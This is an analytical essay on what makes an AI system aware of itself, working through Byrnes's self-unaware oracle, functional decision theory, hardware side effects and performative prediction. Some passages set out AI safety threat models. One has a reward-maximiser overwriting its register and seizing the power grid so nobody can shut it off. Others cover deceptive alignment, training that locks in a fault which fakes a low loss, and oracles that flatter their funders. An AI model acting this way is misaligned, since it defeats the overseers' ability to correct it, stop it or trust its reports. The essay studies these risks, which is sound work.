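A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar objection about human deliberation. People compare options already open to them and end up intending to do something themselves. It would be odd to intend to perform someone else's action. A sceptic can fairly answer that the program's model might call its own moves "A's moves", with no special word for itself. But those moves still have a special role, and for Byrnes's purposes the role matters more than the label.

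Ismael and Pollock, in *So You Think You Exist?*, consider a robot that identifies itself by a built-in description, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed", instead of an "I". This works well in a predictable environment, but the description can turn out to be wrong. If the robot discovers that nothing fits the description, it loses its support for everything it has learned about where objects are in relation to its body. An "I" can't fail in this way because it doesn't describe anything. Ismael and Pollock compare it to the red dot on a map, which picks out a place just by being there.

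They conclude that a general-purpose agent in an unpredictable world needs such a device, particularly if it has goals for its own future and has to learn what it can do. Their argument assumes that the agent thinks by manipulating mental symbols. It also concerns flexible agents, and they admit that simpler ones can do without the device. Their chess-playing agent, for example, has to distinguish the present position from possible later ones but needs no symbol for itself.

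### Information about oneself without a symbol for oneself

Perry never thought that every agent needs an inner "I". In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), he complains that critics have misread him. He had claimed that the word "now" may be essential for explaining to an office-mate why someone is rushing off to a meeting, not that the person rushing off needs a "now" in her head.

Perry had developed this idea in *Thought without Representation* (1986). In its best-known example, the inhabitants of a place called Z-land never travel or talk to anyone from elsewhere, and they have no name for Z-land. When one of them sees rain and says "It is raining", the others close their windows and fetch umbrellas. Their belief concerns Z-land, because only rain there would make it true, but nothing in their words or thoughts has to stand for the place. They never need to ask where it is raining.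 If they started getting weather reports from the next valley, they would need to distinguish the two places.

An agent can carry information about itself in the same way. In a later example of Perry's, a drinker sees a waiter put down a full mug of beer. Because of where his eyes are, he also learns that the mug is in front of *him*, and he stretches out his arm and drinks. The same movements would bring a different mug to a different drinker in another bar, so one design can work for millions of creatures without any of them needing an inner word for itself.

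Ismael and Pollock describe an artificial agent with cameras in the corners of a ceiling, electronics in a box between them, and robot hands on small carts that move around the floor. Its vision can use a fixed map of the room, with no point marked "here". It can discover which hands it controls by comparing the hand movements it senses with what it sees. It never needs to settle whether it is in the box, in the hands or in both. Ismael and Pollock think it would still need some way of representing *its own* hunger and *its own* movements, so it would have a self-symbol but perhaps no location.

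Whether a system with no self-symbol counts as self-unaware depends on which of Byrnes's descriptions is used. A robot's model might contain only entries such as "cup, 40 centimetres ahead, 10 to the left", and its gripper might close by a fixed rule when a cup comes within reach. No entry stands for the robot or its movements, so the robot seems to be self-unaware by Byrnes's definition. But Byrnes also described his goal as a model in which the system's "own physical instantiation does not have any special status". The robot fails this standard because it measures every distance from its own camera.

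The definition seems to be the better guide to what worried Byrnes. A zero point on a map doesn't help a system trace how its own outputs affect the world. If the robot compared the results of reaching left and right, it would be self-aware like the planner, even though neither has a symbol for itself.

A system that is self-unaware in this sense can still do harm. A commenter on Byrnes's post recalled, without naming a source, a program that learned to win a competition by taking up so much memory that its rivals on the same computer ran out. The program had no information about the rivals. Like the drinker's action, its strategy worked because of where it was running.

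### One program on two machines

Suppose one computer in Oslo and another in Lima run the same deterministic program on the same input. The program has its own text, the complete history of both computers, and a map of the world. Lingens could compare what he saw with what he had read, but a comparison like that can't show either run of the program which computer it is on, because both computers receive the same data.

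The best the program can do is to divide its confidence. Say it prints a probability $p$ that it is running in Oslo, and an engineer scores each copy by its squared error. The total is

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2$$

which is smallest when $p = 1/2$. With three copies in Oslo and one in Lima, the total is $3(1-p)^2 + p^2$, and the best answer is $p = 3/4$, provided the engineer counts every copy's error equally.

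In Perry's terms, two copies that both contain the sentence "this computer is in Oslo" are in the same belief state but have beliefs about different computers.

Facts about the program itself, such as its length, hold for both copies. Once the program has calculated its answer, it can also use the fact that every correct copy with the same input will reach that answer. A program that has this kind of knowledge knows itself as an algorithm, a procedure that many machines can carry out. Knowing oneself as a machine means having information about a particular machine, such as its temperature or the city it is in.

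The first kind is more than third-person knowledge. Running a certain program is a property that some things in the world have and others lack, so in Lewis's terms it doesn't correspond to a proposition. A program could find its own text in a library of a million programs and treat it like all the rest. When a programmer uses Kleene's theorem to give a program its own text, the theorem guarantees that the text is the right one, but the programmer still has to write the instructions that treat it as the program's own.

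### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, base a theory of choice on this kind of self-knowledge. An agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and ask which output of that function would have the best result. If $f$ is the function, $x$ its input and $V$ the value of the outcome, the rule is roughly

$$a^* = \arg\max_a E[V \mid \text{suppose } f(x) = a]$$

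The supposition applies wherever something computes $f(x)$, including in other machines and at other times.

The standard test is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing \$1,000. A predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose the agent is a program, and the predictor predicted its choice by running a copy of the program on a description of the problem.

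Causal decision theory treats the contents of the closed box as fixed. If the box is full with probability $p$, taking it alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars and taking both boxes is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$. Taking both is worth \$1,000 more whatever $p$ is, so the causal agent takes both. Its copy did the same yesterday, so the closed box is empty and the agent gets only \$1,000.

The functional agent supposes that the function returns "closed box only". Then yesterday's copy returned that too, and the box contains \$1,000,000. If it supposes that the function returns "both", the box is empty and it gets \$1,000. So it takes the closed box. The prediction doesn't even have to be very reliable. If it matches the function's output with probability $q$, the closed box alone is worth more when

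$$1{,}000{,}000q > 1{,}000{,}000(1-q) + 1{,}000$$

which is true whenever $q$ is above 0.5005.

An evidential agent would also take one box, because doing so is good news about what is inside. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory does better than evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a liking for smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. The evidential agent avoids smoking because smoking would be bad news about whether it has the lesion. The functional agent smokes if it likes to, since the lesion doesn't compute its decision function.

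Proponents of functional decision theory claim that it does better than causal and evidential decision theory in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her \$1,000 on arrival. Once in town, a causal agent gains nothing by paying, and neither does an evidential agent, who already knows that he is safe, so a driver who predicts well leaves both of them in the desert. A functional agent pays because the output of his decision function also determined whether the driver would take him.

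In Newcomb's problem, the program runs once in the predictor's office and once in front of the boxes. With the same input, neither run can tell which it is. The functional agent doesn't need to know. A causal agent does, at least if it cares about what the later run receives. If it gives each possibility a probability of one half, taking only the closed box is better by

$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

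dollars, because it may be the run that determines whether the box is full. If someone convinces it that it is standing in front of the boxes, it switches to taking both. The functional agent doesn't switch, as long as the predictor gave its copy the same announcement. It makes no difference that the announcement was false in the predictor's office.

### The agent and the empty box

Many philosophers object that the theory requires agents to turn down money they could simply take. In a variation that illustrates the objection, both boxes are transparent. The predictor runs the program on the input "the large box is empty" and fills the large box if the program would still take only that box. The predictor makes a mistake one time in a hundred.

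A program that would take only the large box even if it saw that the box was empty will usually find it full. It can then take both boxes, because the predictor tested only its response to an empty large box, and it averages $0.99 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 990{,}990$ dollars. A program that would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty averages $0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$ dollars. The functional agent is therefore the first kind of program. But one time in a hundred it sees that the large box is empty and still takes only that box, leaving the \$1,000 behind.

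A defender will rightly say that anyone choosing a program in advance would choose this one. The critic can accept this and still say that the best program to have may sometimes make a bad choice. I don't think the numbers settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether to evaluate the program or the choice.

A more technical difficulty is that the function has only one value on a given input. If it returns "closed box only", then supposing that it returns "both" is like supposing that 17 × 23 is 400, and it isn't obvious what else would then be true. The program that took five dollars instead of ten went wrong by reasoning from a supposition of this sort. It is also unclear what counts as computing the same function. A lookup table may give the same answers as a planner, but if someone filled it in without using the planner, it is hard to see why the planner should treat the table's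 answers as its own choice.

Even if these objections defeat the theory as an account of rational choice, it describes an agent that someone could build, at least for simple problems like Newcomb's. Such an agent is self-aware by Byrnes's definition, since its model singles out the output of its own function and whatever depends on that output. But the model does not single out either the computer in the predictor's office or the one in front of the boxes. An oracle could reason about its readers in the same way from only the information that some computer runs its program and that people read the result, so hiding which computer it runs on would not prevent this.

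The functional agent does need to recognise its own program. Suppose it studies the predictor's computer, reads the program running there and correctly works out what that program will do, but doesn't realise that the program is its own. Even with a map showing both computers, it will treat the prediction as settled, take both boxes and find the closed one empty. Like Perry in front of the mirror, the agent has an accurate description of itself, but its failure to recognise itself costs it \$999,000.

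## What physical hardware adds to a computation

The story of the functional agent that failed to recognise its own program depends on there being a fact about which program the predictor's computer was running. Anyone who opened the computer would find only voltages, and would have to treat some as 0s and others as 1s to identify a program. A theory of implementation specifies when such a pairing of physical states with program states is good enough for an object to count as running the program.

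### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that a suitable pairing nearly always exists. He claimed that every ordinary object runs every program that has finitely many states and no input.

Take a program for a traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green, changing once a minute. A rock in a field changes slightly all the time as it warms up, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let $p_1, \dots, p_6$ be its states in six successive minutes, and define

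$$\text{green} = p_1 \text{ or } p_4, \qquad \text{amber} = p_2 \text{ or } p_5, \qquad \text{red} = p_3 \text{ or } p_6$$

Under these definitions, the rock goes through green, amber and red twice, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next, so it has run the traffic-light program for six minutes. Under other definitions, it ran some other program in the same six minutes.

Putnam accepted that an object running a program with inputs and outputs must respond to the right inputs with the right outputs. But he thought any object that does so runs every program with that behaviour, however much the programs differ internally. The two-line lookup table in the lever box would then also be running the planner, and whether "this computation represents its own actions" is true of a machine would depend on which definitions someone picked.

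David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a program also specifies what would happen in states and on inputs that never occur. Putnam's definitions cover only what did happen. If a walker had kicked the rock in the second minute, the rock would have entered a physical state that the definitions don't cover, and nothing would make that state count as red. A real traffic-light controller, by contrast, goes from amber to red on both hot and cold days.

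Chalmers conceded that this requirement is too weak. An object that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings can meet it for every program that takes no input. So he also required the parts of a program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object, which must affect one another as the program specifies. A program with ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible states, and in each of them all ten parts must go to the right next value, which makes 10,240 conditions. If a rock had an even chance of meeting each condition, its chance of meeting them all would be $2^{-10240}$.

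This separates the planner from the tables. Some part of the computer running the planner stores 0.9, the chance that pressing after a bell brings food. If an engineer changes it to 0.1, the planner waits the next time the bell rings. The two-line table has no such part. The table with 29,282 rows takes the chances as input but goes straight from them to an answer. An engineer could change the planner's choice by interrupting it just after it reads off the value for pressing and overwriting that value, but the table's run has no corresponding step.

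On Chalmers's account, an engineer can find out whether a machine runs a program with an action variable by interfering with the machine. But running such a program doesn't make the variable stand for anything the machine does. If the engineer connected the planner to a garden sprinkler instead of the lever, the same comparison would determine when the lawn gets watered. The program's structure makes it choose between two settings, and the wire to the lever makes pressing the lever its action.

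Chalmers also accepted that a machine running a complicated program runs many simpler ones at the same time. The computer in Mexico may run a program with a flagged entry and also, under a coarser description, a program without one. Anyone who claims that a computation represents itself therefore has to specify the program as well as the machine.

### Faults, races and clocks

Real machines meet Chalmers's conditions only most of the time. Suppose a computer multiplies 17 by 23 and gets 391, which is 110000111 in binary. If a stray particle then flips the digit worth 8, the computer will print 399. We would normally say that it is still running a multiplication program but has made a mistake, and that judgment depends on comparing what the computer did with what its designers intended.

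A mistake can carry information that a correct answer can't. Suppose the job is equally likely to run in Oslo or Mexico, and the Oslo computer makes this particular mistake once in a thousand runs and the Mexican one once in ten thousand. Anyone who sees 399 can conclude that the job ran in Oslo with probability

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.0001} \approx 0.91$$

The answer 391 would have left the probabilities almost exactly where they were.

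A program can also use hardware errors to get information about the machine it runs on. Suppose it multiplies 17 by 23 twice and prints a warning if the results differ. In the function that the program is meant to compute, the warning never appears, because 17 × 23 always equals 391. On a real machine, a hardware error sometimes makes the results differ. The program then has a little information about itself as a machine, and that information didn't come from its input.

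Race conditions can have a similar effect even when no part is broken. For example, if a counter stands at 5 and two processes each add 1, the counter ends at 7 when one finishes before the other starts. If both read the 5 before either writes, both write 6. The result depends on timing, which may depend on how busy or how hot the computer is, so information about the computer can leak into the world model, as Byrnes had warned.

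Timing can matter even if the answer never changes. A machine takes time to multiply 17 by 23, although multiplication as a mathematical function has no duration. A program that reads a clock before and after the calculation can estimate how fast its processor is. The clock readings are also inputs, which a designer who listed only the data files would miss.

### Why language models give different answers to the same question

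Large language models are a more familiar example. They often give different answers to the same question even under greedy decoding, which should always produce the same answer. In greedy decoding, the model scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software always takes the token with the highest score.

Part of the reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it begins with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the other 4 in the same way. If it begins with 4 + 4, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference like this can reverse their order. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a model completes a sentence with "eggs" on one run and "butter" on another.

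But rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of addition should vary from one run to the next. A common explanation was a race between the many cores of a graphics processor, which add their results in whatever order they finish. Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that this is usually wrong. Willison (2025), who found their case convincing, quotes their observation that a typical run of a language model contains no additions of that sort. They put most of the blame on server load. A server processes requests in batches, the size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service, and the software may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size. (*Stochastic CHAOS* lists race-prone operations as a further source, since some software libraries use them for speed.)

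A user may think of the answer as $Y = F(X)$, where $X$ is the question. The server really computes

$$Y = F(X, B)$$

where $B$ is the batch. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. Other people's questions have become an input, which the user can't see. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the variation doesn't come from a random-number generator.

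Rounding differences can have large effects on a language model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports experiments with greedy decoding in twelve settings that differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in batch size. Response length varied significantly between settings with a common 16-bit number format, but the variation nearly disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which round less coarsely. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer were especially sensitive, because a rounding difference that changes an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes to a different answer. Engineers can also remove much of the problem by making the software add numbers in a fixed order regardless of the batch.

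*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions the possibility that an attacker could use these variations to infer something about a provider's hardware, batch size or load. If so, the outputs carry information about the machine that the questions don't contain, but this doesn't give the model a representation of the server. A "butter" that came from rounding looks the same as any other "butter", so a model that reads it back as part of the text has no obvious way to recognise it as a sign of heavy traffic.

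### A circuit that used more than its design

Rounding errors are a nuisance that nobody selected for, but Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) shows what can happen when a process selects for physical effects.

Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. He used a chip with small logic cells that engineers can rewire by loading a new configuration. An evolutionary algorithm generated random configurations, tested each one on the actual chip, and bred new ones from the best, with occasional mutations. Engineers normally give such a circuit a clock so that its parts change in step, but Thompson left it out. After a few thousand generations, he had a circuit that distinguished the tones using surprisingly few cells.

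According to the chip's digital design, some of those cells had no connection through which they could influence the output. Yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value, so they must have affected their neighbours in some other physical way. The circuit also performed worse when he loaded the same configuration into a different area of the chip.

A diagram of the logic gates therefore doesn't fully describe what this circuit computes, or at least doesn't explain why it works. Evolution found this solution because Thompson tested the configurations on the physical chip. It could not have found it in a simulator that modelled only the digital design. The circuit has no world model, and nothing in it represents tones, neighbouring cells or itself.

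### Algorithm Land and the Real World

In the comments on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes separates Algorithm Land from the Real World, which helps explain why he didn't find physical side effects very alarming in themselves. A program that plays chess and has no model of anything else may look many moves ahead, but it searches only paths in Algorithm Land. A brilliant chess move is an unremarkable pattern of transistors in the Real World. Memory operations that happened to broadcast a manipulative radio signal would look like meaningless shuffling in Algorithm Land, even if the signal mattered in the Real World. Searching hard for good moves therefore gives the program no tendency to send radio signals.

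Thompson's circuit acquired its physical tricks through what Byrnes called level-1 optimization, which repeats an action that happened to work. Byrnes accepted that level-1 optimization can always work through Real-World causes, whether or not the system has a world model. Level-2 optimization finds the action by foresight. He thought a system needs two things to do this through Real-World causes: a world model, and the information that its steps in Algorithm Land correspond to events outside it.

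The disasters that worried him are level-2. A program that maximises the number in its reward register might overwrite the register, take control of the building and the power grid so that nobody can turn it off, and then build a larger register. Every step works through the Real World, and he considered the whole series astronomically unlikely by chance.

One commenter replied that evolution has no self-awareness and still produces creatures that preserve themselves, gather resources and become more efficient. Financial markets might be another example. Byrnes put bacteria at level 1, below humans and dangerous AI systems, and thought a self-unaware oracle would not reach even that level. He argued that evolution records its "decisions" in DNA and uses it in the next generation, whereas an oracle with no "my action" flag has nowhere to keep such a record.

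This reply stretches the idea of a flag, because a population of bacteria has no world model in which DNA could be an entry. If a record of what worked is enough for level-1 optimization, a system can keep that record without being self-aware by Byrnes's definition, as the trial-and-error learner in the lever box does. The commenter seems right that lacking a "me" doesn't by itself prevent a system from drifting towards self-preservation.

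The record can even be outside the system. Another commenter imagined many prediction projects, some of which happen to be biased in ways that keep them running. Suppose 50 of 100 oracles make predictions that flatter their funders, and each year funders close 10 percent of the flattering oracles and 30 percent of the others. After five years, about $50 \times 0.9^5 \approx 30$ flattering oracles and $50 \times 0.7^5 \approx 8$ others remain. Almost four in five of those left are flattering, although none of them predicted anything about its funding.

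Byrnes answered that engineers also copy the cameras they like into later versions, and nobody worries about that. The comparison is fair to the engineers' intentions. But unlike a camera, an oracle may influence people's opinion of whether to keep it, through the answers it gives. How serious this is depends on how well the funders can check those answers.

One objection in the same thread was that a system that can't optimize is just ordinary software. Byrnes agreed that he was ruling out one kind of optimization, which is choosing real-world actions for their expected real-world results. A self-unaware system could still search for the bits most likely to come next on a web page, which is also optimization and might take a lot of intelligence.

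### The 0-optimizer

Byrnes then asked for an example of a global catastrophe caused by a system that optimises something without using a world model to search through real-world causes. A commenter offered the "0-optimizer", a program that has only a narrow model of memory and whose only purpose is to fill memory with 0s. After filling its own memory, it finds by trial and error a flaw that lets it write to other programs' memory. It later finds that certain uses of the network bring back more 0s, and the resulting traffic cripples the internet. After several more lucky steps, it produces enough radiation to kill all life on Earth.

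The commenter admitted that the story involves a lot of luck, and Byrnes had already answered stories of this type by saying that chance alone practically never produces such a series of steps. How much luck the story needs depends on whether the program gains something from each step. Suppose there are ten steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance on any try. The chance of getting all ten in a row by accident is $10^{-60}$. But a program that keeps every success and builds on it needs only about ten million tries on average, and the 0-optimizer does gain 0s at several stages.

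Other features of the story favour Byrnes. Most random uses of a security flaw would crash the computer and end the search. People would probably notice a program that was crippling the internet long before it discovered anything about radiation. Unlike a level-1 system, a planner could foresee and avoid both problems. This supports his view that level-2 optimization is much more dangerous, but it doesn't show that level-1 systems are harmless.

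### Reasons for a computing step

Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes asked why each step in a computation happens, instead of whether a world model contains a "me". He first divided the consequences of a step into two kinds. Within-universe consequences occur entirely inside the intended algorithm, as when changing one number makes a later sum larger. Fourth-wall-breaking consequences pass through something outside the algorithm, as when a number appears on a screen and someone reads it. The name comes from theatre, where an actor who addresses the audience breaks the imaginary fourth wall of the stage.

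In a thought experiment that separates the two, the algorithm runs in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean under homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. Within-universe consequences would still occur, for the same reasons, but nobody could read the screen, and even someone who broke into the bunker would find only scrambled numbers.

Byrnes then defined within-universe processing as processing in which no operation is more likely to happen because of its anticipated fourth-wall-breaking consequences. All other processing is fourth-wall-breaking. The anticipation doesn't have to be an explicit forecast. For example, a robot with no world model may move its arm at random, receive a reward, and move it again. The second movement counts as fourth-wall-breaking because it happens partly as a result of the effects such movements have outside the algorithm.

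One commenter found the distinction confusing because every processing step affects the outside world. Byrnes agreed that it does, but wrote that while a butterfly's wingbeat in Mexico may lead to a tornado in Kansas, the tornado doesn't help explain why the butterfly flapped its wings. Similarly, every step of a chess program warms the room a little, but its moves can be explained without mentioning the temperature.

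The bunker experiment can classify the consequences of a step but can't by itself identify the reason for it. Suppose an engineer seals the planner in the bunker and plays it a recording of the bell. Because the planner is deterministic, it repeats the same steps as before and chooses to press, although the lever and food are gone. It still takes that step because its model predicts an outside consequence. To find the reason for a step, the engineer has to look at how the program selects its steps, or at what training kept and why.

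The new criterion also classifies systems differently from the definition of self-unawareness:

| System | Does its world model mark its own actions? | Does it take steps for their effects outside the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a real lever | Yes | Yes |
| Planner with a simulated lever | Yes | No |
| Robot that learns by reward without a world model | It has no world model | Yes |
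| Network that predicts its own recorded activations | Possibly not | Not necessarily |

The two planners can run the same code. If the lever and the food are parts of a simulation, everything the planner anticipates takes place inside the larger algorithm. For this reason, Byrnes classed a simulated robot running any reinforcement-learning algorithm of the time as within-universe. So the criterion applies to a program together with a boundary that someone has to choose. Choosing it may be easy for a sealed simulation and harder for a system connected to the internet.

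Byrnes didn't think the boundary was a perfect barrier. Some people suspect that they live in a simulation, and a few may occasionally try to influence whoever is running it. If they are right, whoever runs the simulation sees a great deal of processing about things inside the simulated universe, then a sudden attempt to affect something outside it. People can easily arrive at such an attempt because they already choose actions by their results and are unsure what the world is like. A predictor that includes such a person in its model might carry out the person's attempts while imitating that person. Byrnes found this logic "pretty sound", but he was mildly optimistic that the planning part of a larger system could learn to avoid detailed imitations of hostile agents.

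### A fault that improves the score

Byrnes thought that a pure predictor would have to make a longer leap, provided that its training used backpropagation. Backpropagation uses the program's equations to calculate how a small change in each adjustable number, or weight, would change the loss, which measures error. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the calculation. Numerical differentiation, which changes each weight slightly and reruns the program, would take 1,000,001 runs for a million weights.

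The two methods respond differently to hardware faults. Suppose that certain weights make the program perform operations that happen to disturb its memory and overwrite the recorded loss. Byrnes wrote $f$ for the loss according to the intended algorithm and $F$ for the loss that the computer actually records. A system with a single weight $\theta$ is enough to show the difference:

$$f(\theta) = \theta^2, \qquad F(\theta) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } 2.0 \le \theta \le 2.1 \\ \theta^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

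The best weight is 0. Between 2.0 and 2.1, the fault makes a bad weight look perfect.

Suppose that training has reached $\theta = 2.05$. The intended loss is about 4.2, and the recorded loss is 0. Backpropagation uses the derivative of $f$, which is $2\theta = 4.1$. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

$$2.05 - 0.1 \times 4.1 = 1.64$$

The recorded loss jumps from 0 to about 2.7, but the fault doesn't affect the weight, which goes to 1.312 at the next step and continues towards 0.

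Trial and error changes the weight at random, measures $F$, and keeps the change if the result is lower. At 2.05 the measured loss is already 0, the lowest possible value, so the weight stays there. A learner that starts at 3 and tries jumps of up to 1 in either direction has a 5 percent chance of landing in the faulty interval on its first try and getting stuck there. Numerical differentiation also stays at 2.05, because the measured loss is still 0 after a small change in either direction, which gives a slope of 0.

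A commenter objected that if a fault improves the loss, the gradient will push towards it, but accepted after seeing the distinction between $f$ and $F$ that this needn't happen. Backpropagation can still move the weight into the faulty interval by accident, for instance from 2.5625, but the next step moves it out again. Byrnes also acknowledged that a fault could corrupt the gradient calculation. He didn't expect training to lock in such a fault and then refine it, as trial and error would.

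The argument doesn't cover backpropagation combined with trial and error. Suppose engineers train ten systems by backpropagation, stop at different times, and keep the one with the lowest recorded loss. If one happens to have stopped at 2.05, they will keep it, so their selection follows $F$. Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the argument either, because it strengthens actions followed by measured rewards, and those rewards may come from anywhere in the outside world.

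### Could outward-directed processing arise because it is simple?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, accepted the gradient argument's premise more readily than its conclusion. He was concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a trained system behaves as its trainers want because it predicts that this will serve another aim of its own. In the comments on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he pointed out that deception can improve a system's training score through its intended outputs alone, without a hardware fault. He also expected training to produce deception mainly because deceptive systems are simple, so training might find a system that tries to affect the outside world even though nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

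Byrnes replied that he had a low-confidence hunch that training a predictor in the right way yields only within-universe processing, but was much more confident that a system with only within-universe processing isn't dangerous. Hubinger's point about simplicity concerns how a system came about, whereas within-universe processing is a property of the finished system's internal workings. For a system that runs a billion low-level instructions to have only within-universe processing, every instruction must happen for reasons unrelated to its anticipated effects on the outside world.

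His example was weight number 9876, with the value 1.2345. One explanation of the value is that the highest-scoring system happens to have it. Another might be that the weight is part of a strategy that exploits a flaw in the memory chips, so the value would have been different with different chips. Both explanations can be true. Simplicity could explain why training arrived at the strategy, but the strategy would still be fourth-wall-breaking.

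Hubinger granted this, then used it against Byrnes's other claim, that fourth-wall-breaking processing wouldn't arise because training gives no incentive for it. If simplicity is another sort of incentive, that argument no longer works.

Byrnes answered that the simplest predictor probably wouldn't plan at all. A robot that runs a factory has to plan, since it must find substitute materials, negotiate with suppliers and repair itself. The simplest successful robot might well therefore be one that plans toward some very simple goal of its own, and behaves well in training to protect that goal. A predictor of text or film doesn't need to act in the world, so leaving out the ability to plan real-world actions would make it simpler without making it less accurate.

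Byrnes also saw that Hubinger might respond that planning ability may not be a separate component that a predictor can leave out. A good predictor already needs a model of the world and some way to search through strategies for processing data, and these may add up to planning without much extra machinery. Hubinger confirmed that this was basically his objection, and Byrnes disagreed, though without "great certainty".

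The disagreement is partly about length of description. In Solomonoff induction, each extra bit of description halves a system's initial weight. A predictor that plans real-world actions would therefore start with $2^{-1000}$ of the weight of one that doesn't if planning took a thousand extra bits, or one eighth if it took three. Gradient descent follows no such exact rule. A predictor that has learned to predict people must already represent how people plan, so a large part of the description needed for planning may be unavoidable. The rest would specify how to apply that machinery to the predictor's own outputs, and neither Byrnes nor Hubinger had an estimate of how many bits that takes.

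## Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor can influence the world without planning to or representing its own outputs, as long as people act on its forecasts and its later data record what happened. For example, a bank may estimate that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charge a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

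### A program that only counts

Suppose a local paper publishes the probability that the town's petrol station will run dry by the weekend. Some readers fill their tanks early if the risk looks high, which makes a shortage more likely. If the paper announces $p$, the station runs dry with probability

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$$

The forecasts come from a program that only counts. Every few years it calculates how often the station has run dry since the last count, and the paper announces that frequency until the next count. Before the paper published any forecasts, the station ran dry one week in five, so the first forecast is 0.2. Readers react, and the frequency rises to $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.3$. The paper then announces 0.3, and the next two counts give 0.35 and 0.375. Each result is half as far from 0.4 as the one before. 0.4 is the fixed point because announcing it makes the probability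 0.4.

This program has no world model, so it certainly has no entry for itself. The loop runs through the readers and the petrol station.

Perdomo and colleagues describe the general case. A model with adjustable numbers $\theta$ produces forecasts, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results when people act on them. The loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a piece of data $Z$. Refitting chooses

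$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

which is the model with the lowest expected loss on the data that the previous model brought about. A model is performatively stable if refitting returns the same model, as it does at 0.4.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and curved like a bowl, and if the data respond weakly enough to a change of model. For squared error and a single probability, "weakly enough" means that $f(p)$ always changes by less than $p$ does. Suppose the station's owner reads the paper too, and orders so much extra fuel that $f(p) = 1 - p$. There is still a fixed point, at 0.5, but a program that starts at 0.2 announces 0.8 next, then 0.2 again, and never gets there. In a harsher example from *Performative Prediction*, the outcome is 0 whenever the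 forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Refitting alternates between 0 and 1 for ever, and no stable point exists. (This is the contrary program again, with the public doing the contradicting.)

The loop doesn't depend on one particular way of training. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), refitting can also reach stable points with neural networks, and a penalty that slows the retraining can prevent large jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the broader result that any algorithm that learns as data arrive will converge to performative stability if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the amount by which an algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

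### A forecaster that represents its influence

Now suppose a second program has the formula for $f$ and chooses the forecast with the lowest expected squared error. If the event has probability $q$ and the paper announces $p$, that error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The term $q(1-q)$ measures how unpredictable the event is, and $(p-q)^2$ measures how far the forecast is from the truth. When $q = 0.2 + 0.5p$, the two terms add up to $0.2 + 0.1p$.

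| Announced $p$ | Probability of a shortage | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The program therefore announces 0, although its model puts the probability of a shortage after that announcement at 0.2. It chooses this somewhat inaccurate forecast because announcing it makes the weekend more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively optimal.

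The distortion can also go the other way. In one version of their example, a coin comes up heads with probability $0.6 + 0.25(p - 0.5)$ when the forecast is $p$. The stable forecast is about 0.63. The optimal forecast is 0.7, which overstates the resulting probability of heads, 0.65.

Representing its own output does not by itself make the second program dishonest. A third program could use the same formula to solve $p = 0.2 + 0.5p$ and announce 0.4 immediately. It also has a special entry for its own announcement, so it is just as self-aware by Byrnes's definition, and its forecast is true.

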